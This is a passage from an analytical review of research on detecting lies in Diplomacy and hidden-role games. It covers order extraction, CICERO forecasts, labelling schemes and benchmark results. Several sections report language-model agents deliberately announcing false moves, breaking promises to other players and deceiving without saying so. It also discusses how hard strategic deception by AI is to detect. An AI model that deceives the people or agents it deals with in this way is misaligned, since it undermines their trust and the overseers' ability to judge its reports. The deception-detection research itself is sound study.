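Italy may not have committed itself to the landing, and a reader could fairly conclude that it and Austria had agreed on nothing. Italy had only asked a question, and Austria answered by suggesting the Aegean Sea instead. Italy called a move to the Aegean or the Eastern Mediterranean "a bit of an overstretch" and said it would be more comfortable committing to the east if Germany were on board. It then apologised because a bad connection had sent its messages out of order.

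The formal counting rule does not cover units that the messages never mention, and Italy never mentioned its units in Naples and Venice. The table shows the result for three readings of the messages and three ways of scoring those two units. Each cell lists the misaligned count first.

| Reading of Italy's messages | Unmentioned orders misaligned | Unmentioned orders ignored | Unmentioned orders aligned |
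|---|---|---|---|
| Italy proposed Greece, and Albania does not match | 4–0, deceptive | 2–0, deceptive | 2–2, deceptive |
| Italy proposed Greece, and Albania is close enough | 2–2, deceptive | 0–2, truthful | 0–4, truthful |
| Italy has not committed to anything | 4–0, deceptive | 0–0, deceptive | 0–4, truthful |

The same conversation and forecast produce six verdicts of deception and three of truthfulness. One of the verdicts of deception has no evidence behind it. Its score is 0–0, and the rule treats a tie as deception.

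A human reader would immediately pick out the attack on Trieste, but applying the rule would not. The attack contradicts the conversation's underlying assumption that a player asking an ally for help will not invade that ally in the same turn, and no proposed order expresses this assumption. The actual prompt was worded more loosely than the rule, so Llama could take the assumption into account, but the prompt did not instruct it to.

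### Extracting proposals as graphs

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* makes the translation a separate step. It uses Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), which turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom. Each node is a concept such as moving or supporting, and labelled links connect it to the people, units and places involved. Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, explains the purpose with the example of Germany promising to support an English invasion of Sweden. Once the promise is in a structured form, a program can check whether the support came. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* also adds concepts from the game to AMR's standard vocabulary, such as demilitarising a province. Unlike an older formal language for Diplomacy programs, AMR allows gaps, so a graph can record a move without specifying which unit makes it.

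Trained annotators converted 8,878 utterances from the labelled games. They could see the sender, the recipient and the map.

| What the annotators found | Utterances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No intended move to record | 4,412 | 50% |
| A unit's type, location or nationality missing | 3,306 | 37% |
| Agreement to something unstated | 562 | 6% |
| Complete information | 598 | 7% |

Only about one in eight utterances that contained anything to record was complete. The gaps come from how people write, so even a perfect reader of English would have to fill them from the board and the earlier conversation.

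The researchers then trained a parser, a program that converts English into AMR, on these graphs. They scored it with Smatch, which measures how much two graphs overlap, from 0 to 100. A parser trained on general English scored 22.8. Training on Diplomacy messages raised the score to 61.9, and identifying each message's sender and recipient raised it to 65.4. Replacing pronouns and some abbreviations with full names raised it to 66.6. The small final gain suggests that abbreviations are a minor problem once a parser has seen thousands of examples.

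A graph can score well and still get the meaning wrong, so a score of 66.6 does not mean that two thirds of the messages were parsed correctly. Dan (2026), in *Scoring Both Directions*, took correct graphs in a related notation, replaced every concept name with nonsense, and found that they still scored 79.2. Yuen, Chan and Mishra (2026), in *Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation*, report that a leading parser for general English scores 84, slightly above the 83 that human annotators score against one another. That parser can still get the central fact wrong. In a sentence about a student who left, it made a teacher the person leaving. In Diplomacy, a similar mistake would attribute one country's promise to another.

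A more practical test used the parser to help find broken commitments. The detector flags a message if the sender committed to an order that is not among the sender's final orders. It checks only orders that the message mentions, so Italy's unmentioned units don't affect it, but it also could never detect the attack on Trieste. In a sample of 4,792 messages, it flagged 39. Experts considered 20 of these to be lies and found eight more that it had missed, which gives a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.71. Both figures are rough because the sample contained only 28 lies.

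Some of the false alarms came from bad translations. In one exchange, Turkey offered to cooperate if Italy retreated from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy agreed to do so if an attack forced its unit out of Serbia. The parser turned this into a promise to move to Serbia, and the detector then reported that Italy had broken it. But Italy had promised a conditional retreat, and retreats have their own phase after the spring and autumn moves, as *DipLLM* (2025) explains. The parser also sometimes produced impossible moves from replies as short as "Sure", which agree to something stated in someone else's message.

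The detector looked back only one message, so it also missed agreements that players reached over several messages. It missed false promises of alliance too. When Turkey proposed working together, Italy replied "Of course!" That was a lie, but Italy hadn't named a move that a program could check.

A current language model might do better than a parser from 2024, though the closest tests are not encouraging. Dan gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 three worked examples and asked it to convert English sentences into formal graphs. It scored 65.5, against 91.0 for a program with a hand-written grammar, and only 1.4% of its graphs were exactly right. However, it usually identified the right words and struggled mainly with the grammar's own naming and linking conventions. Diplomacy's notation is far easier to learn because the game has only a handful of order types and 75 provinces. Order extraction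 should therefore be tested separately, since this result doesn't show that current models would fail at it.

### How much better translation would help

The best evidence on this comes from CTRL-D, a detector trained by Wongkamjan and colleagues, which uses AMR to extract proposals and estimates what each player would gain from them. It caught 19 of the 80 lies in the test set. For 41 of the 61 it missed, it had no logical form to work with. The researchers corrected the errors in the other 20 by hand, and recall rose from 0.238 to 0.300.

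After the correction, CTRL-D caught five more lies but still missed the other 15, so translation errors explain only a minority of its failures, even where it had a proposal to evaluate. If it had caught all 20, its recall would have been 0.49.

The correction did not apply to the 41 lies without a logical form. Some of them may have contained proposals that the parser missed. Wongkamjan and colleagues observe that none of the 41 lies belonged to the category they call deceptive moves, but they assigned the categories by searching for keywords.

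| Category | Keywords | Lies | Share of all 842 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive moves | support, move, attack, retreat, convoy, hold, bounce | 286 | 34% |
| Feigned trust or loyalty | trust, friend | 28 | 3% |
| False excuse | sorry, busy | 27 | 3% |
| Withheld information | no idea, not sure | 24 | 3% |
| Other | none of the above | 459 | 55% |

(The rows add up to 824, leaving 18 lies unaccounted for.)

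The printed examples show that the method easily misses orders. One player wrote, "I'm covering Marseilles, Paris, and Belgium", which is a claim about three provinces, but the method classified the message as withheld information because it began with "Not sure". Another wrote, "I can settle for survival. Deal." The method classified this as "other", though it may have confirmed an agreement that contained many orders. The search can also find an order where there is none, since a word like "support" or "hold" need not refer to one.

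Even with generous allowance for such mistakes, many lies would remain that no translator could turn into orders. For example, one sender marked "I am a bit new at this stuff, sorry" as a lie, but the message contains nothing about the board.

A separate translation step can also introduce errors that hide a broken promise. Germany wrote that its army in Kiel "will move to munich and Munich will move to bohemia", using the same name first for a destination and then for the army already there. Germany broke this promise, but CTRL-D missed it because of an error in the logical form, while Llama caught it from the original text. A program that evaluates only the extracted orders cannot recover from such an error, whereas a language model can go back to the message.

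### Misreading the board

Translation also depends on knowing the position, and the older models often got it wrong. After reviewing GPT-3's answers from January 2023, one of the expert players who worked with Banerjee and colleagues listed its typical mistakes:

- It put units in the wrong place, thought that distant provinces were neighbours, and misunderstood where countries were and how they related to one another. It also got the score wrong, along with the rules on building and moving units.
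- It misreported which moves players had made, or assumed that because one move had failed another had too. It treated a failed attempt to take a centre as a lie, though the player had tried to do it.
- It cited the wrong message as the lie. It forgot that players were also talking to others, and when someone mentioned an earlier lie to a third country, it took this as a sign of lying now.

The list has no counts, so it doesn't show which errors were common or how many changed a verdict. But citing the wrong message must have lowered GPT-3's score, because if it identified a lie but gave the number of an honest message, the scoring program would record both a miss and a false alarm.

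A sample the researchers gave their experts shows several of these problems. France had thanked another player for keeping Piedmont demilitarised. The AI commentary called this a lie because France had moved an army from Burgundy to Munich. But Munich does not border Piedmont, and the message was about what the other player had done.

The prompts probably made such errors more likely. GPT-3's prompt listed the provinces each country occupied, but not whether each held an army or a fleet. It pooled each country's neighbouring provinces into one list, which showed that France bordered Piedmont but not from which province. The explanation of the rules left out convoys. Llama's prompt gave the type and position of every unit but not which provinces were adjacent, so the model had to rely on its training for the map.

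Llama's false alarm over the French army in Munich came from a more basic mistake, misreading the order "A MUN H", in which "H" means "hold". It also interpreted France's message, "I am supporting Tys to Wes", as a promise to support an Austrian move, although the message does not specify whose unit was moving.

Even models from 2025 make mistakes with orders. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed every legal order except supports for other countries' units. Most models made more errors as they gained units, but OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o3-pro made hardly any more. This suggests that stronger models are better at keeping track of a crowded board, though writing one's own orders is a different task from working out someone else's from a conversation.

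Presentation also mattered. Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, gave more successful orders when the researchers repeated the possible moves in a short list and left out the history of earlier orders. Llama's lie-detection prompt had no list of legal orders.

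## Why a predicted move does not reveal what the sender intends

Identifying a lie in Diplomacy requires knowing both what a player promised and what the player meant to do when writing the message. Even a program that translated every message into orders perfectly would provide only the promises. Nobody could give Llama the sender's intentions, so Wongkamjan and colleagues gave it CICERO's predicted orders instead. These describe what a strong player might do in the sender's position, which may differ from what this sender has decided.

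### A forecast that leaves out the conversation

When CICERO plays a game itself, it predicts every player's moves from the board and the dialogue so far, and it recalculates its own plan whenever it sends or receives a message (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models*). In one position CICERO, playing France, offered England a truce. After England agreed to leave the English Channel, CICERO estimated an 85% chance that England would do so and moved its own fleet back as agreed.

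By contrast, the predictions in the lie tests came from a dialogue-free policy, a rule that gives each possible set of orders a probability without taking messages into account. Its forecast would have been the same whether England had accepted the truce, refused it or never replied. This is a serious handicap in a game where people talk to change each other's moves. A player seldom has a reason to support a neighbour's attack until the two have agreed on it, so the policy is especially likely to miss orders that result from an honest agreement.

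*More Victories, Less Cooperation* gives a rough estimate of how often negotiation changes a player's plan. Human players entered their planned moves before each round of negotiation. The researchers counted persuasion as successful if a player submitted an order that another player had suggested and that was not in the original plan. People tried to persuade each other in about 8% of their messages, and 21.1% of these attempts worked. That is about 40 successes in the 2,276 messages between humans, close to the 35 broken commitments the researchers detected in the same messages.

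Both counts come from automatic detectors that make mistakes, but changes of plan were clearly not rare compared with betrayals. A forecast that matched every player's original plan would have been wrong about all 40. If a persuaded player had written back with an honest promise to make the new move, comparing the promise with that forecast would have made it look like a lie.

### From a mismatch to a lie

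Using predicted orders to detect lies relies on a chain of inferences:

1. CICERO predicted a different order from the one the sender promised.
2. The sender will therefore not play the promised order.
3. The sender therefore did not mean to play it when writing the message.
4. The message is therefore a lie.

A prediction can easily differ from what a player does, because many positions offer several good moves. CICERO's policy spreads its probability over many sets of orders, but Llama was given only one set. Suppose each predicted order had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. An honest player who promised one order would then contradict the prediction 20% of the time. An honest player who promised two orders would be judged deceptive 36% of the time if a tie, with one order matching and one not, counted as deception, as it did under alignment judgment.

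People also play differently from CICERO. Its training penalised it for straying too far from human behaviour, which should make its predictions more realistic, but it still won 20 of the 24 games in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Humans playing Austria averaged one supply centre at the end of the game, while CICERO averaged 7.9 in the same role. Final scores do not show how often their orders differed, but people would be very unlikely to do so much worse if they chose the same moves as CICERO.

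Even a correct prediction of the sender's final orders does not show what the sender intended earlier, because plans change. In an example from the same paper, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden, then goes to Denmark to defend against France and does not tell England.

CICERO can break a promise without having intended to lie. It bases its messages on the moves it currently plans, revises the plan as the talks go on, and submits the latest version. The researchers detected broken commitments in 53 of its 6,960 messages to humans. Some of these were probably detection errors, since only about half of the detector's flags were right. Others may have been badly generated messages, because experts who checked CICERO's unfiltered messages in 126 positions found that 7% did not fit its plan. The rest would be promises that matched the plan when sent but not at the deadline.

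A promise that matches the sender's orders is also weak evidence of honesty, because the lie may be in another part of the message. In one message from the labelled games, a player announces a move to Belgium, asks for support there and hints at favours next year in return. The player marked the message as a lie. If the player did move to Belgium, the only claim that a program could check against that turn's orders was true, and the lie was elsewhere, perhaps in the hint about favours.

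### How much a mismatch should change a player's mind

A worked example shows how weak the evidence from a mismatch can be. Suppose that 5% of messages are lies, and that the forecast contradicts 80% of the lies and 30% of the honest messages. These rates are invented. Among 1,000 messages there would be 50 lies, 40 of which contradict the forecast, and 950 honest messages, 285 of which also contradict it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a mismatch means a lie:

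P(lie | mismatch) = (0.80 × 0.05) ÷ (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.040 ÷ 0.325 ≈ 0.12

A mismatch between the message and the forecast raises the probability of a lie from 5% to about 12%, and a match lowers it to about 1.5%. The forecast is informative, but a player who broke off an alliance at every mismatch would be wrong roughly seven times out of eight.

The next table changes one rate at a time.

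| Change | Lies that mismatch | Honest messages that mismatch | Base rate | Chance that a mismatch means a lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 30% | 5% | 12% |
| Every lie mismatches | 100% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Half as many honest mismatches | 80% | 15% | 5% | 22% |
| Few honest mismatches | 80% | 5% | 5% | 46% |
| Hardly any honest mismatches | 80% | 1% | 5% | 81% |
| Twice as many lies | 80% | 30% | 10% | 23% |

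A better program would help most by reducing the share of honest messages that contradict its forecast. Even if every lie produced a mismatch, the probability that a mismatched message is a lie would rise only from 12% to 15%, whereas halving the honest mismatches would raise it to 22%. A mismatch would make a lie more likely than not only if fewer than about 4% of honest messages contradicted the forecast. The program would have to predict nearly every order that honest players promise, including those they had agreed to a minute earlier. The base rate of lying also has a large effect, but it depends on the players, so a better program cannot change it.

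Several mismatches between one player's messages and CICERO's forecast are weaker evidence of lying when a single forecasting error can explain them all. If a player sends three honest messages about one plan and CICERO has predicted that plan incorrectly, all three will contradict the forecast.

Llama's verdicts in the real test were less informative than the mismatches in this example. Under direct judgment, a lie was only 1.2 times as likely as an honest message to be flagged, whereas in the example it is 2.7 times as likely to produce a mismatch.

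### What went wrong in the false alarms

Wongkamjan and colleagues attribute Llama's 412 false alarms to its reliance on the predicted orders. They suggest that Llama would do better if it accounted for the many orders available to players and did not treat alternatives to the predicted ones as necessarily deceptive. They do not report how many of the messages fitted this pattern, so the finding does not show how much of the problem this reliance explains.

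Llama misread the order to hold in Munich, but its reasoning about the French message on the western Mediterranean would have been wrong even if CICERO had predicted an attack on Germany. The promise did not involve Munich, so France could have attacked Germany and kept its word in the same turn.

CTRL-D made only one false alarm on the same test set. Germany had told Russia that Austria wanted help pressuring Warsaw and that Germany did not intend to give any. It also promised not to interfere with a Russian move into Galicia if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden from England. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. CTRL-D's estimates can reveal such a motive, but having one does not mean the sender is lying.

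### Labelling intentions and labelling outcomes

The difference between moves and intentions also affects the labels researchers use to score detectors. Unlike the senders' own labels, outcome labels record only whether the final orders kept the promise. A reviewer or a program adds them afterwards.

| What happened | Sender label | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| The player meant the promise and kept it | Truthful | Kept |
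| The player meant the promise, then changed plans | Truthful | Broken |
| The player never meant the promise and broke it | Lie | Broken |
| The player never meant the promise but kept it after all | Lie | Kept |
| The player lied about something other than their own orders | Lie | None |
| The player had not decided whether to keep the promise | Either | Depends on the final decision |

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* openly accepts one of these disagreements by counting Germany's unannounced switch to Denmark as deception. Germany may not have meant to deceive anyone, but the paper counts the switch because it leaves England with a false belief that England may act on. This is a reasonable measure of the effect on the receiver but a poor test of whether a model can recognise a lie.

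Outcome labels also miss lies about the past. One player in the labelled games excused some earlier orders by claiming to have entered them and then forgotten to change them. The player marked this excuse as a lie, but the next set of orders could not have confirmed or contradicted it.

The main weakness of sender labels is that nobody can check them. Their meaning also varies between studies. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, players could mark a message as true, false or neutral, and could count hedging about an alliance as deceptive. Lie rates from those games are therefore not strictly comparable with the 5% lie rate in the older collection.

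The choice of label also affects how honest people appear to have been with CICERO. The human players marked 273 of their messages to CICERO as lies (5.3%), compared with 45 of their messages to one another (2.0%). But the detector found broken commitments in 1.2% of messages to CICERO and 1.5% of messages to humans, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A researcher with only these outcome labels would have concluded that people were about equally honest with both.

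Bakhtin and colleagues faced a related problem when they trained CICERO to write messages that fit a plan. They needed to know which moves each message in their collection of human games was about. They could not rely on the final orders, because the sender might have lied or might have changed plans after later messages. They therefore trained a model to predict orders from conversations, using only turns in which the players seemed truthful, and showed it each conversation only up to the message in question. The predicted moves matched the content of the message in 97% of a small test set, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

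Predicting a player's move is a good way to work out what a message commits the player to, but it cannot show whether the player meant the message, because the researchers removed the turns that looked insincere.

### AI players that write down their plans

Researchers can ask AI players for a plan before each message. *When Agents Lie*, which won a best paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, did this with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. These models are newer than those in the Diplomacy lie tests, though stronger ones have since appeared. In the main experiments, five copies of one model played ten rounds of a simple game. In each round, every copy wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move.

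The table uses these results to test outcome labels. It flags an announcement if the player did not follow it, and counts it as a lie if it contradicted the player's private plan. The figures are calculated from the shares that the paper reports for three two-option games. In Diners, players split a restaurant bill equally and choose a cheap or an expensive dish. In El Farol, they decide whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than half of them go. In Volunteer, everyone loses unless at least one player makes a sacrifice.

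| Model and game | Announcement contradicted plan | Announcement broken | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Diners | 96.6% | 96.7% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Diners | 26.2% | 26.7% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, El Farol | 49.0% | 36.6% | 74% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Volunteer | 28.7% | 61.9% | 44% | 96% |
| GPT-5.2, El Farol | 21.0% | 49.3% | 32% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer | 19.7% | 29.2% | 4% | 7% |

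Outcome labels work almost perfectly in Diners, where the expensive dish pays best whatever the others choose, so a player has little reason to change plans. In El Farol and Volunteer, the best move depends on what the others do, so their announcements can give a player reasons to reconsider. When GPT-5.2 broke its word in Volunteer, it had rarely planned to. Diplomacy is more like El Farol and Volunteer than Diners, because the value of most orders depends on other players' orders.

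Even a planned falsehood can be harmless. Llama 4 Maverick broke 98.4% of its announcements in Diners, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. All five copies did this, and each earned an average of 2.99 points per round, compared with 2.00 when everyone orders the expensive dish.

These experiments give only limited evidence of the model's intentions. The plan is text the model generated, and it may not reflect what determined the model's choice. The prompt had separate questions about what the model would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. It also repeated the plan before the final choice, which may have made the model more likely to follow it.

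Some of the "lies" that outcome labels missed in Volunteer may also have been honest changes of mind, because each model wrote its plan before hearing from anyone but announced its move after some of the others had spoken. A model might plan not to volunteer, hear that nobody else will, and then sincerely announce that it will volunteer. If it then volunteered, *When Agents Lie* would classify it as having planned to lie and then followed its announcement.

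Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, avoided this problem by having the model choose its move before writing its message, so a later change of plan could not explain a false message. They tested 18 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to reasoning models such as Qwen 3 30B Thinking, in two-player games where each player had two options.

Taylor and Bergen also ran a version in which the other player had already moved, so a false message could not achieve anything. There, 11 of the 18 models sent significantly fewer false messages. This is better evidence of strategy than a mismatch alone, because careless errors should not depend on whether the other player can still react. Still, they do not claim that the models have intentions. Some mismatches may have been defensive. In a cooperative game, models said 244 times that they had chosen the option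 that pays off if both players pick it, when they had chosen the safe one. They made the opposite false statement only 66 times.

### Broken promises between language models in Diplomacy

*Democratizing Diplomacy* studied AI players in a much richer game, but its promise tracking recorded only whether promises were kept. Four models each played France in eight games. The average share of promises that GPT-4o judged to be broken ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2. These figures cannot be compared with the 5% of human messages that are lies, because they are shares of promises rather than of all messages.

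The models broke 66–76% of their promises of support and 60–78% of their promises to attack together, compared with 19–49% of defensive promises and 10–30% of promises to stay neutral. The researchers suggest that models break the promises that would most limit their freedom.

Invalid orders could also explain the same figures. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but must write a valid order to keep a promise of support. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and the paper reports elsewhere that general-purpose models often wrote invalid support orders. If a model did not correct an invalid order when asked again, the system made the unit hold. A model could therefore promise support, try to give it and still be counted as breaking its promise.

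The models also kept a private strategic diary during play. Comparing each promise with the diary entry from the same turn would help distinguish lies from failed orders, but the promise tracking used only the messages and orders.

### Why a written plan may not settle the question

Even a diary might not be enough to show what the sender intends. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples of AI behaviour that they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome.

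One difficulty is telling strategy from habit. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens the door. To look for evidence, an observer could change the situation, for instance by having the owner act clearly sceptical, and see what the dog does. Taylor and Bergen's change to the order of play is the same kind of test.

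Role-play also makes a model's intent hard to judge. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the part of a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President, it described its own posture and expression as if writing a story. It may have been producing fiction without trying to make anyone believe something false. The same doubt applies to Diplomacy, where a model may write treacherous messages because it has learned that players talk that way.

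A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. Gemini, when told that it was Qwen, another company's model, kept to that identity under most questioning. Smith and colleagues think the prompt may have changed its beliefs, in which case its false statements about itself were not lies. If a model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive, the label is usually clear, but a model may also deceive without mentioning deception there.

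Smith and colleagues point out that an observer who knows two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the third. This is easier in Diplomacy than in ordinary conversation, because players mostly want to win and their orders are on record. But different beliefs can still lead to the same order. Germany would move to Denmark whether it had meant to deceive England from the start or had learned of a French threat after making its promise.

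These problems limit what we can learn about people from AI players. According to Smith and colleagues, a language model's beliefs depend far more on context than a human's do, and its goals are less certain. Its honesty can also change abruptly. In *When Agents Lie*, Claude Opus 4.6 broke every announcement in the first round of Diners and only 6% in the second. A detector tuned to that first round would treat lying as almost universal and flag far too many human Diplomacy players as liars. Experienced human players might also break far fewer promises because of invalid orders.

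The method may apply to other settings better than the rates do. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* recorded what people planned before each negotiation but not how their plans changed as they talked. Researchers could ask players to keep their provisional orders up to date and have the game server save a copy whenever a player sent a message. If a player later broke a promise, researchers could check whether the promise already contradicted the player's orders when the message was sent.

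## Evidence from Werewolf and other hidden-role games

A language model that misjudges a Diplomacy message may have mistranslated it into orders, mispredicted the sender's moves or misunderstood what the sender meant. Hidden-role games help separate these failures because they almost remove the first two. In Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves and the rest are on the villagers' side. The werewolves know one another and choose a victim each night. During the day, everyone talks and then votes on whom to eliminate. In a group of eight, a vote has seven possible targets, whereas a Diplomacy player with four units has hundreds of thousands of possible moves. Many important claims, such as "I am the Seer" (a villager who can secretly check other players' roles), need no translation.

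If models also fail in hidden-role games, a large action space cannot be the whole reason they fail in Diplomacy. It could still contribute, since hidden-role games are hard for a different reason. Players must keep track of who knows what, because a false statement that would be a lie from a werewolf may be an honest mistake from a villager.

### One vote between two stories

Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, reduced the game almost to a single decision. Their Mini-Mafia has a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills one villager and the detective learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors talk for two rounds and vote. Typically the detective and the mafioso accuse each other, and the remaining villager has to decide which of them is lying, a choice that random guessing would get right half the time.

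Ten models played 14,000 of these games. Even with only two suspects and no board, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was right 50.6% of the time as the villager, no better than chance. xAI's Grok 3 Mini, also from 2025, was right 85.7% of the time in the same role. Larger models had no consistent advantage.

In one printed game transcript, Diana, the detective, announces that she has investigated Bob and that he is the mafioso. Claude Sonnet 4, playing the villager, calls Bob's reply defensive and says it leans towards believing Diana. The model understands both claims but then votes to eliminate Diana, contradicting its stated view.

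Costa and Vicente summarise the results in a formula, where *p* is the probability that the mafioso wins:

logit(*p*) = *v* × (*m* − *d*)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, *m* is the mafioso's skill at deceiving, *d* is the detective's skill at conveying the truth, and *v* is how strongly the villager responds to the difference. A villager with *v* = 0 votes at random. The formula's squared error on combinations of models left out of the fitting was 77% lower than that of always predicting a 50% chance.

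However, a high *v* helps the villager only when the detective is the more convincing speaker. If the mafioso argues better, a more responsive villager is wrong more often. The benchmark's detection measure therefore partly reflects sensitivity to persuasion. Detectives also did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last, although speaking order has nothing to do with who is lying.

### Labelling what the speaker knew

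*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (Kang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on lies told by people. Its benchmark, MIDA, contains 2,360 utterances from recordings of One Night Ultimate Werewolf, 819 from novices and 1,541 from more experienced players on YouTube. The game has one night and one vote. Some roles can swap cards during the night, so a player may no longer hold the role they think they have.

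The labels depend on what the speaker knew when speaking. An utterance is labeled true if the speaker's private knowledge implies it, false if that knowledge implies the opposite, and neutral if it implies neither.

| Utterance | Label |
|---|---|
| The Seer correctly reports having seen a villager card, unaware that someone has since swapped it | True |
| A werewolf claims to be the Robber, another role in the game | False |
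| A villager with no information guesses correctly that someone is a werewolf | Neutral |
| A werewolf says they don't think their partner is a werewolf | Neutral |
| A player says how they will vote | Neutral |

The first three labels fit the definition of a lie as something the sender means to be untruthful. The fourth does not, because the werewolf claims to believe something they do not. The fifth leaves out insincere promises, which are central to Diplomacy. MIDA therefore tests whether models can recognise lies about facts, not plans.

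Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the labels, using the transcripts, the roles and a record of the night's actions that the researchers had compiled by hand. Human annotators checked a fifth of the novices' utterances and agreed with 96.6% of the labels, but they were revising existing labels instead of starting from scratch, which tends to raise agreement. They did not check the experienced players' games, where lies were more common.

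### Why a score below 50% can beat guessing

Kang and colleagues gave twelve models the rules, the conversation so far and one utterance to label. They ran the commercial models between August 2025 and January 2026. In the novices' games, 84.5% of utterances were neutral, so a program that always answered "neutral" would have an accuracy of 84.5%. None of the twelve models exceeded 76.4%. (The published scores do not fully agree with one another. GPT-4o mini's F1 for neutral utterances requires it to have labelled at least 79% of them correctly, but its overall accuracy implies about 71%. Unreadable answers may have counted as errors in one measure and not in the other.)

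The researchers therefore also report "binary accuracy", the share of true and false utterances that a model labels correctly. The name is misleading, because the model still has three possible answers. Random guessing scores 33.1%, not 50%, so a model that scores 40% is slightly better than chance. Always answering "neutral" scores zero.

The table also gives the F1 for false statements, which is the lying-F1 for claims the speaker knew to be untrue.

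| Model | Binary accuracy, novices | Binary accuracy, experienced | Lying-F1, novices | Lying-F1, experienced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 28.6% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.4% | 34.0% | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5 mini | 10.2% | 11.7% | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5 nano | 14.2% | 14.9% | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.0% | 28.6% | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.7% | 4.4% | 0.06 | 0.12 |
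| Llama 3 8B | 68.5% | 45.2% | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 34.7% | 35.2% | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 51.2% | 20.5% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 33.9% | 12.7% | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.8% | 14.4% | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 56.7% | 42.5% | 0.07 | 0.23 |

The percentages for the novices' games imply that about 127 utterances were true or false. GPT-4o mini labelled 50 of them correctly, and random guessing would get about 42. Random guessing would do at least as well as the model roughly one time in eleven.

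A model can have high binary accuracy and still be bad at catching lies. Llama 3 8B had the highest accuracy, but it caught no lies in the novices' games, where all 87 of its correct answers were for true statements. Its scores imply that it labelled about 400 of the 819 utterances true. GPT-4o had the best lying-F1 in both sets. Its score of 0.42 can't be compared with GPT-4's 0.22 in Diplomacy because the share of lies differs.

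### The retreat to "neutral"

Most of the models made the opposite mistake from Llama 3 and answered "neutral" too often. GPT-5 mini labelled only 13 of the 127 true or false utterances correctly and Claude 3.5 Haiku only six, far fewer than random guessing would get.

Kang and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models cautious and to a weak theory of mind (the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend). The wording of the prompt might also explain it. The prompt defines a neutral statement as one whose truth "cannot be determined based on the speaker's known information". A model that is unsure whether the speaker is lying might answer "neutral" to express its own doubt, although the question is about what the speaker knows.

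Claims about identity show the confusion. Players nearly always know which card they received, so "I am the Seer" is almost always either true or a lie. Yet the models averaged 15.7% accuracy on identity claims by novices and 25.3% on those by experienced players. Experienced players lied in 51.6% of their identity claims, so labelling every such claim false would have been about twice as accurate as the average model.

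The scores cannot show whether the models misread the instructions or failed to consider what the speaker knew. Researchers could find out by asking the models for the probability that the speaker is lying, so that an unsure model could not choose a neutral answer.

The effect of removing the earlier dialogue is also ambiguous. Without it, GPT-4o mini's binary accuracy in the novices' games fell from 39.4% to 13.4%, or from 50 correct answers to 17. Kang and colleagues conclude, plausibly, that judging deception depends on the whole conversation, since a claim to be the Seer is more suspicious if someone else has already made it. But a model guessing at random would still have got about 42 right. GPT-4o mini's overall accuracy also rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, which suggests that it was answering "neutral" more often. The test therefore does not show how much the earlier dialogue improved the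 model's judgment, as opposed to making it answer "neutral" less often.

Visual and audio information about the players did not help GPT-4o mini tell truth from lies either. Adding one video frame left its binary accuracy almost unchanged at 38.6%, and adding information about face, body and voice together lowered it to 15.0%. The researchers' remedies, which included step-by-step prompts and a memory module, raised accuracy to 41.7% at best.

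### When models label their own lies

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had language models play Werewolf and asked each speaker whether its latest statement was deceptive. The researchers scored the other players' judgments of that statement against the speaker's answer. The abstract reports a precision of 71–73%, which would be exceptionally high for lie detection in Diplomacy.

Precision means very little in these games because, according to the results section, speakers labelled 69.4% of their statements deceptive. A listener who flagged every statement would therefore have had a precision of 69.4%. The printed counts, which give slightly different figures, are 702 hits, 213 false alarms, 526 misses and 270 honest statements correctly cleared. By those counts, precision was 77%, and 72% of judgments concerned deceptive statements. A flagged statement was therefore only 1.07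 times as likely to be deceptive as an average one, compared with 1.2 times for Llama 3.1 8B's direct judgments in Diplomacy.

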